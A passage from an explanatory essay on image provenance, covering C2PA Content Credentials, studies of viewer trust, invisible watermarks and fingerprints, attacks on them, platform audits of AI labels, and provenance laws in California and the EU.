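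WITNESS's *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) takes a position between these. WITNESS, which supports people who film human rights abuses, treats provenance as one of several markers of authenticity, alongside fact-checking and forensic analysis. It insists that nobody should automatically discredit content that lacks provenance data. Young and colleagues largely agree. They expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned media as credentials spread, and say that footage of atrocities may need other supporting evidence. Both positions conflict with Rao's simple rule about unsigned messages and seem safer than it.

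### Witnesses who can't safely sign

Some people who own a suitable device still have good reason not to use it. An election specialist who tested C2PA on an observation mission warned of "persecution through metadata", because a record can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its own assessment of possible harms that tools built on the standard could contribute to human rights violations.

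Rao had considered this, so he treated the name as optional. He told the *Journal* that photographers could also leave credentials off entirely, and that Adobe had made this choice a design principle because some users would face reprisals. He accepted the loss of trust as a tradeoff.

Withholding a name gives only partial protection, though, because the time and place of a picture may be enough for the police to work out who was standing there. The standard lets people redact some statements afterwards, including location, but not the list of actions, and the record shows that something was redacted. C2PA also concedes in its documents that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible. A product maker could ignore the guidance on consent, since C2PA can't control how everyone uses an open standard.

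Signing can be hard to refuse even when the software makes it optional. If viewers expect a record for important news, a witness who leaves it off for safety looks the same as a forger who never had one. The loss of trust that Rao accepted would therefore grow as his project succeeded. A newspaper or human rights group could reduce that loss by signing on the witness's behalf, but the witness first has to reach one and trust it with their identity.

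### What viewers make of credentials

Rao's case also depends on viewers reading these records sensibly. The largest experiment so far is encouraging about trust and says little about judgment. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed news previews to 6,114 adults in the US, the UK and Norway in late 2024. The previews came from six real outlets. Some had no credentials and others had one of three amounts of detail. Participants rated the outlets and their images on seven-point scales, with these average gains over no credentials:

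| What participants saw | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Source, date and place | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Full record | +0.50 | +0.77 |

The full record had a modest but real effect, and less trusted outlets such as *The Sun* gained slightly more. The logo alone did very little, and in the US it didn't raise trust in the outlets. This is a problem for Rao's design, because viewers see only the CR symbol until they click.

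The experiment included no AI-generated images, so it can't show whether credentials help people tell real images from fake ones. Where details about an image weren't public, the researchers supplied some, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits. Trust rose anyway, although participants had no way to check the details. The result suggests that a detailed record is persuasive whether or not it is accurate, so a forger with a valid certificate could presumably benefit too.

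The BBC's own tests had less striking results. In Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance*, a project member called the effect "primarily neutral", with some indication of increased trust.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, asked 595 people in the US and UK to judge posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. The information often lowered trust. In their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explain that participants trusted a picture less when its record was incomplete, which can happen because somebody edited it in a program that doesn't support the standard. The loss of trust sometimes made their judgments less accurate. An honest photographer who crops a signed picture in old software could therefore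 lose credibility.

None of these experiments directly measured how people judge a true, unsigned picture when the pictures around it carry credentials. The nearest evidence comes from labels that mark AI images. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 12 Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany in April 2025. Half the images were real and half were AI-made or AI-altered. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label. The labels reduced belief in the marked images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised belief in unmarked images by 0.057. The increase was clear for real images but too small to distinguish from zero for unmarked AI images.

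Marking real pictures might make people more suspicious of unmarked ones, if marking fakes makes them slightly more trusting of whatever is left unmarked. This is an inference, but it has slight support from an earlier experiment with news headlines that Pawelczyk and colleagues cite. Warnings on some headlines had made people believe unmarked headlines more, and "verified" labels cancelled out that effect. A similar result with photographs would support Rao's prediction about unsigned news and the ACLU's fear.

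People also confuse how an image was made with whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), AI labels lowered belief in accurate claims shown with labelled images and raised belief in false claims shown with human-made images. A credential on an old but genuine photograph could likewise make a false caption more believable.

Many viewers already doubt real pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image, and varied whether the photograph had a credit and whether the AI image had a label. Many participants thought the real photograph was synthetic. Their demand for the outlet's newsletter and their rating of its quality were each about 10 percentage points lower. Some of that gap may exist because people who already distrusted the outlet were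 more likely to doubt its photograph. But participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from, and labels did little to correct their mistakes. A credential may therefore have to be much more noticeable than a photo credit to relieve the doubt that worried Rao.

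## How watermarks fit with provenance

A signed record is only useful if it is still attached when somebody looks at the picture, and often it isn't. Social platforms and publishing software commonly delete metadata when they process a file, usually with no intent to deceive. Starling Lab's *Image authentication* gives security as a common reason. Tech Policy Press' *What it now takes to establish a fact* describes a North American newsroom whose photo intake program removed the manifest until the vendor fixed it, after which the newsroom's content management system removed it before publication.

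Rao knew about the problem. In written answers to the Senate in July 2023, he said Congress should require any product or platform that receives provenance metadata to "preserve and display that metadata (and not strip it away)". In his testimony, he had asked for a similar duty to keep artists' names attached to their work. He also testified that the nutrition label "travels with the content wherever it goes". That wasn't true, and the duty would have been unnecessary if it were. Elsewhere in the testimony he said, more carefully, that an artist's identity would travel across platforms that support Content Credentials.

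A law like this could stop platforms from deleting records, but it couldn't do much about screenshots. A screenshot is a new file, so it has no metadata for a platform to preserve. A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is in the pixels.

### What Rao said about watermarks

Rao has said little publicly about watermarks. His clearest remark was on *Decoder*, where, according to the transcript at AIPressRoom, he said that the C2PA specification covers provenance for images, video and audio "and how you use watermarking". He was right about the specification, but he didn't elaborate. His Senate testimony and written answers don't mention watermarks.

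Jones used the term "digital watermark" for Content Credentials in *Fortune*, but the article doesn't quote Rao using it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* criticizes calling Content Credentials a watermark, since a watermark is only one of three parts in the full design. Without an accompanying stored record, a watermark can't show who took a picture or how they edited it.

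### Marking AI pictures and finding lost records

One use of watermarks is to mark AI output. Google does this with SynthID, and OpenAI puts invisible markers in videos from its generator Sora. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) noted that neither company had opened its detection tool to the public. Adobe's Firefly marks its output with automatic credentials instead.

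The other use of a watermark is to reconnect a file with its signed record, and this works equally well for a news photograph. This use fits Rao's argument much better, because an honest photographer wants people to find the mark and has no reason to remove it.

### Recovering the record of a screenshot

The Content Authenticity Initiative calls its design for this second job durable Content Credentials. *To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (2024), by Adobe employees John Collomosse and Andy Parsons, is the main technical account.

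Suppose a photographer exports a signed picture of a flooded street. The program hides an identifier in the pixels as a watermark and computes a fingerprint of the picture. It adds both to the manifest, signs the manifest, embeds it in the file and stores a second copy online. A reader takes a screenshot and posts it, without the metadata. Someone else then sees the screenshot in a browser with a suitable extension:

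1. The extension detects the watermark and reads the identifier.
2. It looks up the identifier in a shared directory, which gives the address of the online store holding the manifest.
3. It downloads the manifest and checks the signature.
4. It computes a fingerprint of the screenshot and compares it with the one in the signed manifest.
5. If the two are close enough, it displays the record beside the picture.

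The fourth step guards against copied watermarks. A forger might copy the flood picture's watermark into an AI-made picture of a riot. The identifier would still lead to a genuine manifest with a valid signature, but the riot picture wouldn't match the flood picture's fingerprint. The forger can't swap in a new fingerprint without breaking the signature.

| Part | What it adds | What it lacks alone |
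|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | The full record and an exact check of the file | Anyone can delete it |
| Watermark | Survives screenshots, and shows that there is a record to look up | Too small to hold the record; people can remove or copy it |
| Fingerprint | Works with nothing hidden in the file, so there is nothing to remove | Matches are inexact, and software has to search for them |

Fingerprints alone would be impractical for ordinary browsing. Collomosse and Parsons point out that a browser would have to run a search for every picture that lacked metadata, which would be slow and bad for privacy. The browser also couldn't tell whether a picture had lost its provenance record or never had one.

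The design needs the other parts because the watermark is so small. In Collomosse and Parsons' test, Adobe's watermark, TrustMark, gets about 96 of every 100 bits right. The program sets aside 28 of the 100 bits to correct errors, which leaves 72 for the identifier. That allows about 4.7 billion trillion identifiers, plenty for the world's pictures, but 72 bits can't hold a manifest or even a digital signature.

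A larger watermark would be easier to see or more fragile. TrustMark's average picture quality in the test was 45 decibels, on a scale where higher means closer to the original. That is a typical change of about 1.4 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Collomosse and Parsons say creative professionals usually reject anything below 40 decibels, which is a change of more than about 2.6 steps.

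Different companies also use different watermarks, so the reader's software has to determine which one to look for. When Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc demonstrated a shared system, they used TrustMark to indicate which company's watermark held the identifier, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative.

This arrangement requires someone to store the record online. The initiative concedes that a photojournalist worried about privacy may not want that, and suggests keeping the metadata attached from the camera to the publisher instead. A photographer who does this has no online backup, so the record is lost if anyone deletes the metadata along the way.

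### Whether to show a recovered record

Collomosse and Parsons would display the recovered record next to the screenshot. Young and colleagues are more cautious in their Microsoft study. They examined 60 combinations of results that a checker could get from metadata, watermark and fingerprint, assuming that a company had created and signed the file on secure servers. Twenty gave high confidence, either because the attached manifest was valid and its hash matched the file exactly, or because a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file exactly.

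The screenshot fails both tests because its pixels aren't identical to the original's, so Young and colleagues class this kind of match as low confidence. They suggest that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies make the lower-confidence ones available to forensic investigators. One of the main attractions of durable credentials is that they survive screenshots, but under Microsoft's approach most readers would never see the result. The same would apply to many ordinary uploads, since platforms often resize or compress pictures.

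Microsoft's caution seems justified. Someone could repaint a small but important detail of the flood picture, such as a street sign, and leave the watermark intact. If the altered picture's fingerprint were still close enough to the original's, the original photographer's record would appear beside the altered picture. Collomosse and Parsons trained their fingerprint software to ignore resizing and react to real edits, and a second program compares each possible match directly. This should catch many alterations, but it can't give the certainty of a hash. A sensible compromise would be to show the stored original next to the screenshot, much like Rao's slider, so readers can compare them.

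### Removal, forgery and unmarked fakes

Collomosse and Parsons accepted in 2024 that people can remove invisible watermarks, and the evidence has since become stronger. Young and colleagues cite researchers who in 2025 removed them almost perfectly, with very little damage to pictures or sound. They concluded in January 2026 that sophisticated attackers can still remove even the most robust invisible marks, and they expect governments to be able to defeat metadata, watermarks and fingerprints together. Visible marks are even easier to remove. OpenAI put a logo on Sora's videos, and Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) found removal tutorials on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the release.

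Forging a watermark can do as much harm as removing one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks*, written during the 2024 election year, Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta warn that propagandists could add an AI watermark to a picture of a real event so that people dismiss it. This tactic becomes more effective as public trust in watermarks grows.

A public watermark reader makes both attacks easier because attackers can use it to test their work. Young and colleagues want companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before releasing these tools. Collomosse and Parsons published TrustMark's code anyway, arguing that a system for everybody can't depend on a secret. Their choice is reasonable when watermarks are used to find lost records, because a forged mark leads to a record that doesn't match the picture. It would be much riskier when watermarks are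 used to label AI output, because software may treat the mark alone as proof that a picture is synthetic.

Makers of harmful fakes can also use a generator that adds no mark. Klyman and DiResta note that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, can't stop users from turning off watermarking. Even OpenAI offered software developers a version of Sora without the logo or Content Credentials, according to the *Post*. The absence of an AI mark is therefore poor evidence that a picture is real, and would be even if watermarks improved.

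These objections weaken Rao's argument less than they weaken plans to label all AI content. He was relying on honest people to sign their work, and a faker who avoids marks ends up with an unsigned picture. A genuine photograph also looks unsigned if an opponent removes its watermark and metadata. That is no worse than having no credentials, unless viewers have learned to distrust unsigned pictures.

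A partial system is still useful. Most stripping happens during routine processing by platforms, and a robust watermark can survive that even if it can't survive an expert's attempt to remove it. Young and colleagues think that combining signed metadata with a watermark would help the public look up records and help investigators in cases involving amateurs. An internal Microsoft analysis suggested that combining several methods might bring additional benefits, although the expected benefit of each method was low for some kinds of harm. Klyman and DiResta, who are otherwise sceptical, think watermarks are worth pursuing because they create some friction for the average user and probably reduce the volume of manipulative content.

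Visible marks can help software as well as people. When NewsGuard showed ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok videos with the Sora logo, the chatbots usually cited the logo as evidence that the videos were AI-generated. The logo also seemed to prompt them to search more thoroughly for fact-checks. But Grok described one fake as a segment from "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

### Which platforms keep the record

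In October 2025, *The Washington Post* posted one Sora video on eight major platforms with the default settings, after confirming that the file carried Content Credentials identifying it as AI-generated. All eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube warned viewers, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee.

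That test used only one video, but a larger test found similar problems. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33%.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* gives these results:

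| Platform | AI content labeled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% of images (15 of 105) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn. Much of the remaining trouble came from incompatible metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's generator used an ordinary metadata tag, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA manifests. Instagram seemed to read only the tag and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest looked for both but missed Google's more complex manifests. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI correctly, so correct labeling is feasible. IPTC, which publishes the tag Meta used, recommends that generators add both.

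These audits checked for labels, but a platform can label a picture and still delete its provenance record. They also used only AI content, so they don't show what happens to signed news photographs, which were Rao's main concern. In August, Shruti Agarwal, a scientist at Adobe Research, said that many platforms remove metadata during upload (Adobe Research, 2026), which suggests that signed photographs still often lose their records.

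### Rao's proposed duty and the law

Governments have since passed provenance laws, but most of the duties now in force concern marking AI output. Rao's proposal to preserve and display records is closest to a part of the California AI Transparency Act that takes effect on January 1, 2027. California passed the act in 2024 and expanded it in 2025 through a bill, AB 853.

| Law and who must comply | Main duty | Start date |
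|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2): companies providing AI generators | Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-made | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for systems already on the market) |
| California: companies providing AI generators | Add a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one and provide a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| California: large online platforms | Show provenance data and don't knowingly strip it | January 1, 2027 |
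| California: sites offering AI models for download | Don't knowingly offer generators that omit the required disclosures | January 1, 2027 |
| California: makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Give users the option of recording provenance | January 1, 2028 |

In Europe, the grace period for older generators ended on December 2, 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, this was the only extension to Article 50 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the EU adopted in June. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to mark content that was already circulating before August 2. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced voluntary practical guidance for companies. None of these measures requires a social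 platform to keep the manifest on a photographer's picture.

Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that California's duties on generators began on August 2. The detection tool they require may conflict with Microsoft's warning about giving attackers something to test against, though a company could presumably reduce the risk with a tool that checks signed metadata.

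The platform rule is narrower than Rao asked for. He wanted Congress to cover "any product or platform", while California covers social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users, according to the National Law Review. *California AB 853* prohibits these platforms from "knowingly" stripping provenance data or digital signatures, and only "to the extent technically feasible". The ban covers only data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. A small newspaper's publishing system could therefore keep deleting manifests, and a large platform might argue that its software deleted them by accident.

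TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* puts the penalty at $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue, so a photographer whose provenance record disappears can't. The rules may change, since a rewrite called SB 1000 was still pending when the first duties took effect in August. Another bill, AB 2713, would extend the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download from a platform, according to CalMatters.

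Young and colleagues report that China's rules on AI-generated media already forbid people and organisations to delete, alter or conceal the required labels. Those rules protect labels the government requires on synthetic content, whereas Rao also wanted to protect records that photographers and artists chose to attach.

California's act requires generators' disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider this beyond current technology. They also worry that platforms will have to display any provenance data in a widely adopted format, including ordinary camera metadata that nobody has signed. Anyone can change the date in such metadata, so a platform that followed the rule could present an old photograph of a flood as today's news.
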